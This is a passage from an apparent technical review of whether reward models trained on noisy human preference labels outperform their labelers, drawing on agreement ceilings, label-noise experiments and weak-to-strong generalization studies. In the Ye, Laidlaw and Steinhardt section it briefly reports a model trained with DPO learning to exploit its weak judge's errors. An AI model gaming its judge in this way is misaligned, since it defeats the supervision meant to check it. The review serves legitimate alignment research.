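The paper tested both assumptions on images of 20 to 40 colored shapes, asking ten crowdworkers which color or shape was most common. On the shape task, an annotator was right more often when another annotator was right (58.6%) than overall (54.2%), as the ceiling requires. When the majority answer was wrong, a weaker model was right 57.9% of the time and a stronger one 89.5%, but judging from those percentages, there were probably only 19 such images. The models also worked by detecting and counting the objects in each image, which is very different from predicting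 what crowdworkers would say. The experiment therefore offers little reassurance about reward models. The paper recommends collecting some correct answers wherever possible to check the assumptions.

The method certified several models on published language tasks. In SNLI, a test of how two sentences are logically related, the annotators' ceiling was 87.9%, and one model matched the panel on 91.9% of 10,000 examples. The confidence that this model beat the average annotator was above 99.9%. On a test of whether sentences are positive or negative, a model scored 3.2 points above the ceiling, but with only 1,821 examples the confidence was at most 62%.

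These figures come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a sample of N items overstates a rate by t or more to e^(−2Nt²). It works for any distribution but needs a lot of data. Anthropic's researcher comparison used 320 comparisons. With that many and a ceiling of 82.8%, the model's agreement with the panel would have to be about 12 points above the ceiling for 95% confidence.

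OpenAI's larger reward model does not exceed the labelers' ceiling on any of the four sets of summaries. It matched panels 72.5% to 80.0% of the time, and the ceilings were 77.7% to 84.1%. The model does exceed the tighter ceiling for two options, given by the formula for p, by 2.2 points on the summaries written after reinforcement learning and by 0.9 points on the news summaries. But its agreement rates on those sets have standard errors of 9.8 and 6.1 points, respectively.

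Failing this test isn't evidence that a model is worse than the labelers. If the model were right 84% of the time and the labelers 80.5%, it would match a panel of three only about 77% of the time and fail, because a panel that small makes too many mistakes to show such a small lead.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test of whether a language model represents a group of annotators better than one of the group's own members does. The test is designed for researchers who want to replace some annotators with a model. It requires at least three annotators and, in most of the paper's examples, 50 to 100 items.

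The test leaves out each annotator in turn. On every item, it compares the model with the annotator left out, scoring each by the share of the remaining annotators who agree with them. Suppose two annotators choose the first summary and a third chooses the second. When the third is left out, a model that chose the first summary wins, and a model that chose the second ties. When either of the other two is left out, the remaining annotators disagree with each other, so the model ties whichever summary it chose.

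For each annotator, the researchers calculate how often the model wins or ties and how often the annotator does. They then test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin, ε. They correct for the number of annotators tested, and the model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The margin, ε, reflects the cost of people's time. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore pass while being a somewhat worse judge than the people it replaces, and a margin of 10 points is larger than any lead in the founding studies of reward models. Claiming that a model is better requires ε = 0. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four language models, models passed with a margin below 0.05 on only one of ten datasets. On the dataset closest to reward modeling,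 where experts chose between two chatbot conversations or called a tie, none of the six models tested without examples in the prompt passed, even with a margin of 0.2. These models were prompted and had not been trained on the annotators' choices.

Counting how many annotators a model beats prevents one weak annotator from making the model look good. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats their average of 60 but only one of the three people. The test doesn't prevent this if all the annotators are weak, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how often the annotators agree.

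They also prove that the best possible judge on this test always predicts the majority vote. Such a judge wins or ties on every item, no matter which labeler is left out. The test can therefore rank a model that copies the majority above one that is always correct, as agreement rates can.

A variant for a single expert is closer to the researcher comparison. It scores the model and each non-expert on whether their judgments match the expert's, then counts how many non-experts the model beats. If ε = 0 and the non-experts are the labelers who supplied the training data, this variant directly tests whether a reward model judges better than its labelers by the expert's standard.

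The original test needs the same annotators to judge many of the same items, which rarely happens in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. The model passes if the mixed panels show at most 10% more disagreement than the all-human ones.

In simulations with known answers, the test on 100 items passed 88% of the models that were better than the annotators, and the test on 200 items passed 98%. It passed fewer than 5% of the worse models. But the basic simulations used tasks with four possible answers, and the smallest advantage in them was about 6 points of accuracy on average. The test needs more items when the advantage is smaller or when there are only two possible answers.

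The researchers could check the test against correct labels on one real dataset, in which people classified photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. On most of the datasets where people compared AI-generated outputs, agreement between annotators was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues advise against applying the test below that level, because a pass would not mean much when annotators agree so little. The summarization labelers' agreement, about 0.37 on a comparable scale, would be high enough. Omar and colleagues also note that a bias shared by people and the model limits every test that relies on human labels.

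### Separating stable opinions from slips

When two labelers disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may hold different opinions that they would give again if asked later. A reward model that overrides mistakes is removing errors, but one that overrides stable opinions may just be reproducing the majority view.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed a way to separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's own answers. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked the same question many times. They use questions that people answered more than once to estimate how often a recorded label differs from the primary label. For datasets without repeated questions, they approximate this rate from the overall pattern of answers.

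With two options, the basic idea takes only a little algebra. If a person departs from their primary label with probability f each time, the agreement formula applies to that person's own two answers, with 1 − f in place of p. Someone who repeats their choice 68% of the time, like the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, therefore slips about 20% of the time. If 65% of recorded labels favor output A, the share of people whose primary label is A is

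(0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 75%

The slips had made opinion look more divided than it was.

The result for summaries would depend heavily on f. If labelers slipped 10% of the time, their primary labels would agree about 79% of the time instead of 68.6%, and a good deal of real disagreement would remain. If they slipped 19.5% of the time, slips would explain all of their disagreement. Asking labelers to judge some pairs again would help tell these cases apart.

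On some tasks, most of the disagreement remains. Gordon and colleagues studied a popular dataset of toxic online comments, measuring performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). Developers had reported scores of 0.95 against the annotators' combined verdicts. Against people's estimated primary labels, even a hypothetical model that perfectly predicted the combined verdicts could score only 0.73. Scores on standard image-recognition tasks changed little under the same correction.

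Judging summaries is probably more subjective than recognizing objects and less subjective than deciding what counts as toxic. The correction would show how many people stably prefer each summary, but not whether they are right, because someone who is always fooled by confident false answers also has a stable preference.

### A study that could settle the researcher comparison

None of these methods can replace a good reference judge from outside the labeler pool. In a decisive study, the reward model, several of the labelers who trained it and several independent experts would judge the same new pairs. To avoid two weaknesses of the summarization study, the experts should not have trained the labelers or written their instructions, and nobody should be able to declare a tie.

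The number of pairs depends on how small a lead the study needs to detect. As in Anthropic's comparison, it also depends on how often the model and a labeler choose differently, which was on 29.2% of pairs in the summarization study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead L at the usual 5% significance level, a study with one labeler per pair needs about

7.85 × (0.292 − L²) / L²

pairs. Averaging over five labelers per pair removes some of the noise and, given the study's agreement rates, reduces 0.292 to 0.166.

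| Model's lead over a labeler | Pairs needed, one labeler each | Pairs needed, five labelers each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 22,900 | 13,100 |
| 2 points | 5,700 | 3,300 |
| 3 points | 2,500 | 1,400 |
| 5 points | 910 | 510 |

By the same formula, the roughly 110 comparisons in OpenAI's researcher study were enough to reliably detect only a lead of about 14 points or more. Anthropic's 320 were enough to detect a lead of about 8 points or more if its model and crowdworkers differed at the same rate. Neither study had much chance of confirming a lead of the size it reported.

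If the accuracies inferred from the summarization table are right, the model should agree with the majority of three experts about 3 percentage points more often than a labeler does. A study with 1,500 pairs, five labelers and three experts would probably detect this difference. It would require 12,000 human judgments, less than a fifth of the comparisons OpenAI collected for training.

The experts would need to be better judges than OpenAI's researchers appear to have been. The majority vote of three people who are each right 84.2% of the time is right about 93% of the time, compared with almost 95% for five labelers who are each right 80.5% of the time. The experts should therefore have more time than the labelers and access to outside sources, and should record their choices before discussing them. Having both groups judge a tenth of the pairs again a few weeks later would also show how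 much of their disagreement comes from slips.

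## Controlled experiments with labels made wrong on purpose

Researchers who corrupt labels themselves still have the correct ones, so they can check whether a model trained on the corrupted labels is right more often than those labels. Agreement rates alone can't show this. But the errors are artificial, so the results apply to reward models only as far as those errors resemble the ones labelers make. The errors follow no pattern in the simplest experiments, and the model can predict every error in the most extreme ones.

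### Random wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones. For each correctly labeled image, they added up to 100 labels chosen at random. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a random label is right one time in ten. At the highest noise level, the correct digit therefore received about 11 of every 101 labels, and each wrong digit received about 10. A network trained on these labels still classified 91% of new digits correctly.

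The experiments on harder tasks used less noise. With ten random labels per correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with five random labels per correct one, a network's top five guesses included the right category 70% of the time. Larger networks generally tolerated the noise better. On the digits, the simplest network's accuracy fell to 40% at the same noise level where the best network scored 91%.

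In these runs, each image had both its correct label and several random ones, whereas most pairs in preference data have only one label. But Rolnick and colleagues also ran a version in which the random labels went to other images, and accuracy was essentially the same. This supports the idea that a model can combine labels across different items about as well as it can combine several labels for one item.

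Noise greatly increased the amount of data the network needed. To read 90% of digits correctly, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. This raised the total number of training labels from 22,000 to 510,000. With the same number of labels, clean ones always gave better results.

Rolnick and colleagues then kept 20 noisy labels per correct one but made certain wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong digit was about as frequent as the right one, and then it dropped. Errors that favored digits that looked like the right one, as human errors probably would, did slightly less damage than errors that favored arbitrary digits.

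A comparison of two outputs has only one possible wrong label, so the equivalent threshold is an error rate of 50%. Slips by tired labelers should usually stay below that rate, but trap pairs, which most labelers get wrong, exceed it. The experiment does not show what a model learns from a mixture of ordinary and trap pairs, because its errors depended at most on the digit and never on the particular image, while labelers' mistakes depend heavily on the particular pair.

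### Reversed labels in preference data

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that corrupted labels for reward models built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The experiments used two datasets, one about harmlessness and one drawn from comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. A smaller GPT-2 model learned from correct labels and then estimated, for 4,000 new examples, the probability that a reply was the preferred kind. The researchers reversed between 10% and 50% of these estimates, so that 0.9 became 0.1, and then trained a larger GPT-2 model on the full set.

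With the standard loss, accuracy fell considerably as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 40%. At 40%, four wrong labels in every ten cancel four correct ones, leaving a net of two correct labels, and 4,000 examples is a small dataset for such a weak signal. A loss based on the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, held up best and sometimes scored 3 points above the next best loss. The Hellinger distance has a maximum, whereas the standard loss puts no limit on the penalty for a surprising label, so a few reversed labels that the model confidently disagrees with can have a large effect on it.

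The paper plots its results for 10% to 40% label reversal and lists exact accuracies only for 50%. At 50%, models trained with the standard loss scored 50.0% to 56.2% on the comparisons from Bai and colleagues. This is roughly as expected, since labels reversed at random half the time contain no information.

On the harmlessness dataset, though, the same loss scored only 30.8% to 40.4%, and all seven losses scored below 50% for every combination of models. Random reversals should not make models wrong so consistently. Perhaps the runs shared one unlucky set of reversed labels. Yao and colleagues treat the differences between losses at this level as signs of robustness, but they are weak evidence of it when the labels no longer indicate which response is better.

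These reversals resemble accidental misclicks because they don't depend on what the reply says, but people make most of their mistakes on examples that are hard to judge. Reversing an estimate of 0.55 hardly changes it, while reversing one of 0.95 creates a confident mistake on an easy example. The experiment therefore did most of its damage on examples that labelers usually get right, and human mistakes at the same rate would probably do less harm.

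### Pairs on which labelers disagree

Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on pairs with different levels of agreement among real labelers. The model trained on a mixture of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was the least accurate.

The low-agreement model's scores also had almost no correlation with experts' ratings of quality (−0.13 for coherence and 0.09 for the choice of important content). The model did worse than ROUGE-1, a version of the word-overlap measure, on all four qualities the experts rated.

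The model trained on random pairs had no such weakness and also avoided the mixed model's weakness on factual consistency. Its correlations were 0.47 for coherence, 0.69 for factual consistency, 0.76 for fluency and 0.60 for important content.

The labelers' mistakes in this experiment are real, but their effect is hard to isolate. When labelers split evenly, the two summaries are often about equally good, and a model would learn little from such a pair even with a perfect label. Reversing labels avoids this problem because the pairs stay the same.

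### Labels from a weaker model

Unlike random reversals, most human mistakes depend on the content of the example. To get errors of this kind, Burns and colleagues trained a small, weak language model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out what the student could have achieved, they also trained the larger model on correct labels and called the result its ceiling.

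Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor in one experiment was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right on 56.6% of photographs. A classifier built on a newer vision model scored 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from correct ones. It therefore recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy it reached with correct labels (7.6 of 18.3 points).

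On standard language tasks, a GPT-4-class student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On the comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 70%, a recovery of 10% would put the student at 61%. First training the student to predict the text of the replies, without showing it which ones people preferred, raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points.

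The "correct" labels in the reward-modeling test were human choices. Random mistakes in the test labels shrink all the gaps in the formula by the same factor, so the percentage stays the same. But the 10% measures only how well the student recovered the labelers' judgment, including any systematic errors in it.

A weak model also differs from a group of labelers in that it gives the same pair the same label every time, so a majority vote over its labels is no more accurate than a single label. Yao and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student's performance converges to the supervisor's.

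Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the reward-modeling task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have added about 5 percentage points to the recovery, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

### Errors that the student can predict

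In an appendix to the same paper, Burns and colleagues directly tested how the pattern of a supervisor's errors affects what a student learns. They gave science questions to a mid-sized language model and recorded its internal representation of each one, a long list of numbers. The supervisors were simple classifiers that used only the first part of the list. The student used the whole list, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the numbers that supervisor didn't use. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct labels and then labeled another 13,000 for the student.

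The student hardly improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied many of the supervisor's mistakes.

The researchers then replaced these labels with equally accurate ones whose mistakes were random. This time, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The model and the share of wrong labels were the same as before, so the difference came from whether the student could predict the errors.

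Human labels probably contain both kinds of error, and one version of the experiment combined them. The researchers took the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers from the list and reversed some of them at random. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the reversals. It removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the majority copy does in the example with trap pairs.

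Burns and colleagues also trained full language models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had their mistakes in different places. Depending on the run, the wrong labels went to the longest questions, the shortest, those on which a well-trained model was least sure, or those on which it was most confidently right. Results varied widely between these patterns. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training, but when the longest questions had the wrong labels, students picked up the errors quickly. The result for long questions is a bad sign for reward models, because they can detect length as easily as these students could, and labelers' preferences are known to vary with it.

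In the most extreme test, the researchers added the weak supervisor's answer to each question, so the student could match the supervisor's labels by copying them. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. They also tried a modified loss that favors the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. This loss had raised recovery to about 80% on the original tasks, but recovery was only about 5% when the question included the supervisor's answer.

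Burns and colleagues call random errors "very disanalogous" to the human errors they ultimately care about. Their main experiments may be too optimistic for a related reason. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, perhaps because their earlier training had not prepared them to predict small models' mistakes. But that training included an enormous amount of text by people, so human mistakes may be easier for them to predict and therefore to copy.

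### Unreliable demonstrations and comparisons

Developers usually train a language model on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, before training it on comparisons between answers. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) made both kinds of data unreliable by using a small language model to produce them. One version of the small model wrote the demonstrations, and another, trained as a judge, chose between pairs of answers from the larger model being trained. The tasks were grade-school math, database queries and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe instructions.

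After training on the flawed demonstrations, the larger model did better than the small model it had learned from in all four combinations of task and models, though much worse than it did with correct demonstrations. Further training on the comparisons, which should have improved the larger model, brought little or no gain and sometimes made it worse.

On the math task, the researchers replaced the small judge with one that checked outputs against the correct answers and always chose the better output. Training on comparisons then helped again, even when the larger model had started from flawed demonstrations. The small judge's unreliable comparisons therefore seem to have stopped the progress.

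The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without first building a separate reward model. DPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and only a narrow range of penalties produced any improvement. With a smaller penalty, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, and with a larger one, it could not change enough to unlearn what it had picked up from the flawed demonstrations.

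Ye and colleagues got better results from the same judge by using it to correct the demonstrations. When the judge preferred the model's own answer to the original demonstration, they replaced the demonstration with that answer, then retrained the model on the revised set. Repeating this process brought further gains, but more rounds of DPO did not. The method also beat DPO when people working under time limits supplied the demonstrations and comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model.

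The time-limited workers resemble real labelers more closely than any other source of wrong labels in these experiments, although haste may cause more slips than shared misconceptions. The small models' errors are more systematic, and Ye and colleagues expect systematic errors from unreliable supervision on complex tasks, where mistakes come from faulty reasoning or social bias. But they measured the final language model and did not compare a reward model's judgments with its supervisor's.

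### Weak labels and unfamiliar data

OpenAI's 10% figure came from a single private dataset. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the design on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A small reward model, the teacher, learned from the original labels on half of the training data and then labeled the other half for a student with about 8 billion parameters. The researchers also trained the larger model on the original labels. They tested every model on new comparisons from its own dataset and on the other two datasets that covered the same trait, helpfulness or harmlessness.

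The table gives the results for ordinary training on the helpfulness datasets, with each model tested on its own dataset. Llama is a family of language models from Meta, and Qwen is one from Alibaba.

| Dataset and model family | Small teacher | Student | Larger model, original labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 32% |
| Anthropic Helpful, Llama | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 99% |
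| UltraFeedback, Llama | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful, Qwen | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 173% |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | −89% |

The recovery percentages vary widely because most of the gaps are small. The 173% represents a lead of less than half a point over the teacher, while accuracy typically varied by up to 0.8 points between repeated runs. The accuracies themselves are more informative. Including the harmlessness datasets, the student was more accurate than its teacher in nine of 12 cases, usually by 1 to 5 points.

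In five of those cases, the student also beat the larger model trained on the original labels, by between 0.2 and about 1.5 points. All five involved Anthropic's comparisons or the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Denoising could explain this for Anthropic's data, where a single crowdworker judged most pairs. The teacher had already averaged out some of the random mistakes in those judgments, so its labels may have been cleaner than the originals. HelpSteer3 draws on several annotators per pair, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so both probably had less random error to remove. The leads are small enough that chance could account for some of them.

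Changing the dataset lowered scores far more than the weak labels did. The larger Llama model scored 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons when trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, and 72.6% when trained on Anthropic's own labels. Averaged over all such transfers, changing the dataset lowered scores by 5.2 points even with original labels. Ordinary training on the weak teacher's labels lowered them by only another 1.2 points.

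Le and colleagues reduced that extra loss to 0.2 points by penalizing the student when its internal representations drifted too far from those it had before this training, but their method did not remove the loss caused by the change of dataset itself. Some of that loss may not be error, because a model can learn one group's standard well and still disagree with another group that wants something different. The datasets differ in their prompts, instructions to labelers and reply length. The preferred reply averages 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data.

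The teacher's mistakes in this study resemble a human labeler's more than random label reversals do, because the teacher learned from people's choices on some of the datasets. It probably picked up some of their systematic errors and added others typical of a small model. But the tests treat the original labels as correct, so a student's answer counts as wrong whenever it corrects a mistake that the labelers shared.

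### Learning which labels to trust

One way to keep a student from learning its supervisor's errors is to remove the worst labels before training. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when only about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. The summarization labelers' agreement rates imply an accuracy of around 80%, so removing their worst labels probably wouldn't have helped. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that their reward model did no better without the low-confidence labels.

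*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a better signal than the weak supervisor's stated confidence. A small neural network, the trust function, estimates the probability that an answer is right from the supervisor's internal activity as it finishes that answer. The researchers train this network on questions with known answers, apply it to new questions, and train the student only on the answers the network rates most likely to be right.

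They tested this on quizzes, competition math and chess puzzles. In the table, the "unfiltered" student trained on the same number of weak labels without the trust function.

| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | Student, unfiltered labels | Student, trusted labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quizzes, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Quizzes, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
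| Math, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

On the quizzes and math problems, students did nearly as well with trusted labels as with correct ones. But they could already answer many of the questions. The largest OLMo2 model scored 73.8% on the quizzes before any of this training, 31 points above its teacher, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure gains starting from the untrained student's score. By that measure, training on trusted labels produced 96% of the gain that correct labels produced, and training on unfiltered labels produced 12%. The formula from Burns and colleagues starts from the teacher's score instead, and would have put the student's recovery at 81% before any training on the teacher's labels.

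In chess, the largest Qwen3 student did better with trusted labels than with correct ones. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, but choosing equally easy puzzles without checking the answers did not help this student. Some of the official answers were also not the best moves. About 5% of the trusted moves differed from the official ones, and a strong chess program often rated the trusted moves higher. When the researchers restored the official moves, the student's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.6%.

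Human labelers have no internal activity that a trust function could use, although their response times or past accuracy might serve as a substitute. The harder problem is that a trust function has to train on examples whose correct answers are known. For preferences, the nearest equivalent is a researcher's or expert's choice, which may contain the same systematic errors as the labelers' choices. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Their trust functions also became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from quizzes to chess.

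## Denoising or weak-to-strong generalization

In the controlled experiments, models canceled out unpredictable labeling errors but copied predictable ones. Human labelers make both kinds, so a reward model's small lead over a single labeler could come from denoising alone, which leaves shared mistakes in place. The model could also be correcting some of those mistakes, which is the more ambitious meaning of weak-to-strong generalization, though these two effects may be hard to separate.

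### The case for denoising alone

A model that reliably gives the majority's choice will agree with labelers more often than they agree with one another, so denoising alone can explain a small lead in agreement. If the model does nothing more than denoise, it is an imperfect copy of the panel, and a large enough panel should judge at least as well by any outside standard. In the summarization study, even small panels seemed to do so, agreeing with researchers 6.4 ± 5.1 points more often than the larger reward model did.

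Researchers call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms the experts it learned to imitate. *Transcendence* (2024) analyzes a simple case in which one expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. If the expert picks at random on 40% of two-option questions, half of those picks are right anyway, so the expert is right 80% of the time. A model that learned these choices perfectly would give the right answer a probability of 80%. If it chose answers in proportion to their probabilities, it would be right as often as the expert.

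The model does better at a lower temperature, a setting that exaggerates whichever option it already favors. With two options, a probability p becomes

p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ))

where τ is the temperature. A probability of 80% rises to 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The paper proves that the model outperforms such an expert at every temperature below some threshold. Researchers who count a reward model's higher-scoring output as its choice are in effect using a temperature of zero.

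Lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate on pairs that most labelers get wrong. In the earlier example, a fifth of the pairs were traps on which only 30% of labelers were right. A model that had learned the labelers' choices perfectly would be right on 16% of the traps at a temperature of 0.5 and on none at zero. Its accuracy over all pairs would still rise from 66% to 75% at 0.5 and 80% at zero.

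*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this route skill denoising. It works if the experts' errors are uncorrelated, all the experts answer the same mix of questions, and the test contains only kinds of questions that appeared in training. The paper distinguishes it from two other routes. In skill selection, the experts know different subjects, and the model learns each subject from the experts who know it. In skill generalization, the model answers questions that none of the experts could.

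Skill selection could matter for chatbots, because Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies in their own conversations. Suppose nine in ten labelers would prefer a polished but wrong answer about tax, but most of those who ask the assistant about tax are accountants. A reward model trained on the accountants' choices could be right where a randomly chosen panel is wrong, just by reproducing the accountants' judgments. So unless the developers assigned pairs of replies to labelers at random, beating a panel is not good evidence that a model corrects mistakes the labelers share.

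### The case for weak-to-strong generalization

If the lead over a single labeler is real, it meets the literal definition of weak-to-strong generalization, since the model performs better than the typical person who supervised it. The effect of model size is a stronger argument. A small model and a large one trained on the same comparisons receive the same votes, so if they only counted votes, they would be equally accurate. But Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the model's size raised its accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.8 points, while doubling the number of labels raised it by less. The larger model must have contributed something beyond the votes, presumably knowledge from its earlier training on text.

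A larger model should also be better at denoising, which is a problem for this argument. Given how often the summarization labelers agreed with one another, a model that perfectly predicted their majority would have agreed with an individual labeler up to 80.5% of the time. The larger reward model agreed 70.8% of the time, so it could have improved by nearly 10 points without correcting any mistake the labelers shared. At 1.8 points per doubling in size, closing that gap would take more than five further doublings, to roughly 280 billion parameters. The trend might not last that long, but the measured benefit of size is well within what denoising could produce.

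The literal definition also depends on who counts as the supervisor. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor, flaws included, recovers none of the performance gap that Burns and colleagues measured. In the trap example, a model that copies the majority recovers 14 of the 34 points between a single labeler and perfection, or 41%, if that labeler is the supervisor. It recovers 0% if the supervisor is the majority, so the interesting claim is that a reward model can beat the majority.

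Wu and Sahai (2025) proved in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that a student can overcome a teacher's consistent mistakes in an idealized setting. Each example is a very long list of random numbers, and its correct label depends on the sign of one hidden combination of them. A weak teacher trains on n correctly labeled examples and then labels n^u new ones, where u is greater than 1 (about 32,000 new examples if n is 1,000 and u is 1.5). A stronger student trains only on the teacher's labels. Both models are linear classifiers that fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, with the smallest possible weights.

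The teacher's accuracy in this setting approaches 50% as the problem grows. The student can imitate the teacher perfectly, because its features include all of the teacher's. Even so, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if it receives enough weak labels, and 50% if it receives too few. In some versions, the accuracy of a student trained on the original n correct labels also approaches 50%, so a very large number of labels that are barely better than chance can be more useful than a small number of correct ones.

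The student succeeds because its features emphasize the hidden combination more than the teacher's features do. The teacher's mistakes are spread thinly over a huge number of other directions, and the student's features give those directions little weight. The student still memorizes the wrong labels, but this barely affects its answers on new examples, which is why statisticians call the overfitting benign. Wu and Sahai required that the student be able to imitate the teacher perfectly, partly to exclude independent label noise, which they consider a more trivial case. By their standard, averaging out misclicks would hardly count as weak-to-strong generalization.

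This proves that a student can correct consistent mistakes, but human labelers' mistakes look harder to correct. A preference for length or confidence follows a few features that language models detect easily, rather than being spread thinly over thousands of minor directions. Wu and Sahai also cite theoretical work by Somerstep and colleagues (2024), who concluded from a different setting that ordinary training on weak labels tends to fail. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports experiments in which strong students overfit significantly to weak supervisors' mistakes. It also warns that filtering out the wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student weak on hard ones.

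### Why the contrast may be partly false

Labeling errors on different pairs cancel out only if the model already represents the features those pairs share. A reward model gets most of those features from its earlier training, so even plain denoising depends on prior knowledge.

What counts as noise also depends on the model. In a version of the earlier trap example, the two replies in an ordinary pair sound equally confident, but in a trap pair the false reply sounds more confident. Four models learn from the same labels but differ in what they can detect.

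| What the model can detect | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on trap pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither truth nor confidence | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence only | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Truth only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 80% |

As before, the model that detects only truth cannot distinguish the pairs that mislead labelers from the rest, so it fits the correct majority of labels and learns to prefer true answers. The model that also detects confidence learns that labelers choose the true answer when both answers are equally confident and the more confident answer otherwise. It therefore reproduces their systematic error and judges less accurately than the model that detects only truth.

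The table also shows why a benefit from model size is hard to interpret. Confidence is probably easier to detect than truth. If a small model detects only confidence and a larger one detects both, accuracy rises from 40% to 80% with the same labels, though neither model gets any trap pairs right.

A 2025 Alignment Forum post explains weak-to-strong generalization by proposing that a student trained on mostly good data learns the intended rule because, of all the rules the student can express, that one fits the data best. This explanation applies equally well to denoising. The post adds that the explanation probably understates the role of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

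*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turns a similar idea into error bounds. Its teacher always gives the same example the same label, so there is no random error to average away. The paper calls it pseudolabel correction when the student is more accurate than the labels it trained on. Earlier bounds could not explain this. For a teacher wrong 20% of the time, one of them guarantees only that the student is wrong at most 64% of the time on the examples the teacher labeled.

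Their explanation relies on neighbors, which are examples that the student represents similarly or paraphrases of the same text. Suppose mislabeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors, and the student usually gives neighbors the same label. The student can then repeat one of the teacher's mistakes only by also getting many correctly labeled neighbors wrong, which makes it fit the training labels worse.

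A simplified version shows how much of this the student needs. Take examples that share one correct answer out of two options, and let α be the share that the teacher gets wrong. Suppose the student always gives neighbors the same label and repeats a share u of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose also that the neighbors of those repeated mistakes include at least a share c × u of the correctly labeled examples. Lang and colleagues call this property expansion, and c measures its strength. The student disagrees with the teacher on those neighbors and on the mistakes it did not repeat, which together make up at least

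(1 − α) × c × u + α × (1 − u)

of all examples. A student that is right everywhere disagrees with the teacher only on the teacher's mistakes, a share of α. Repeating any mistakes therefore makes the fit worse whenever c is greater than α / (1 − α), which is 0.25 for a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time.

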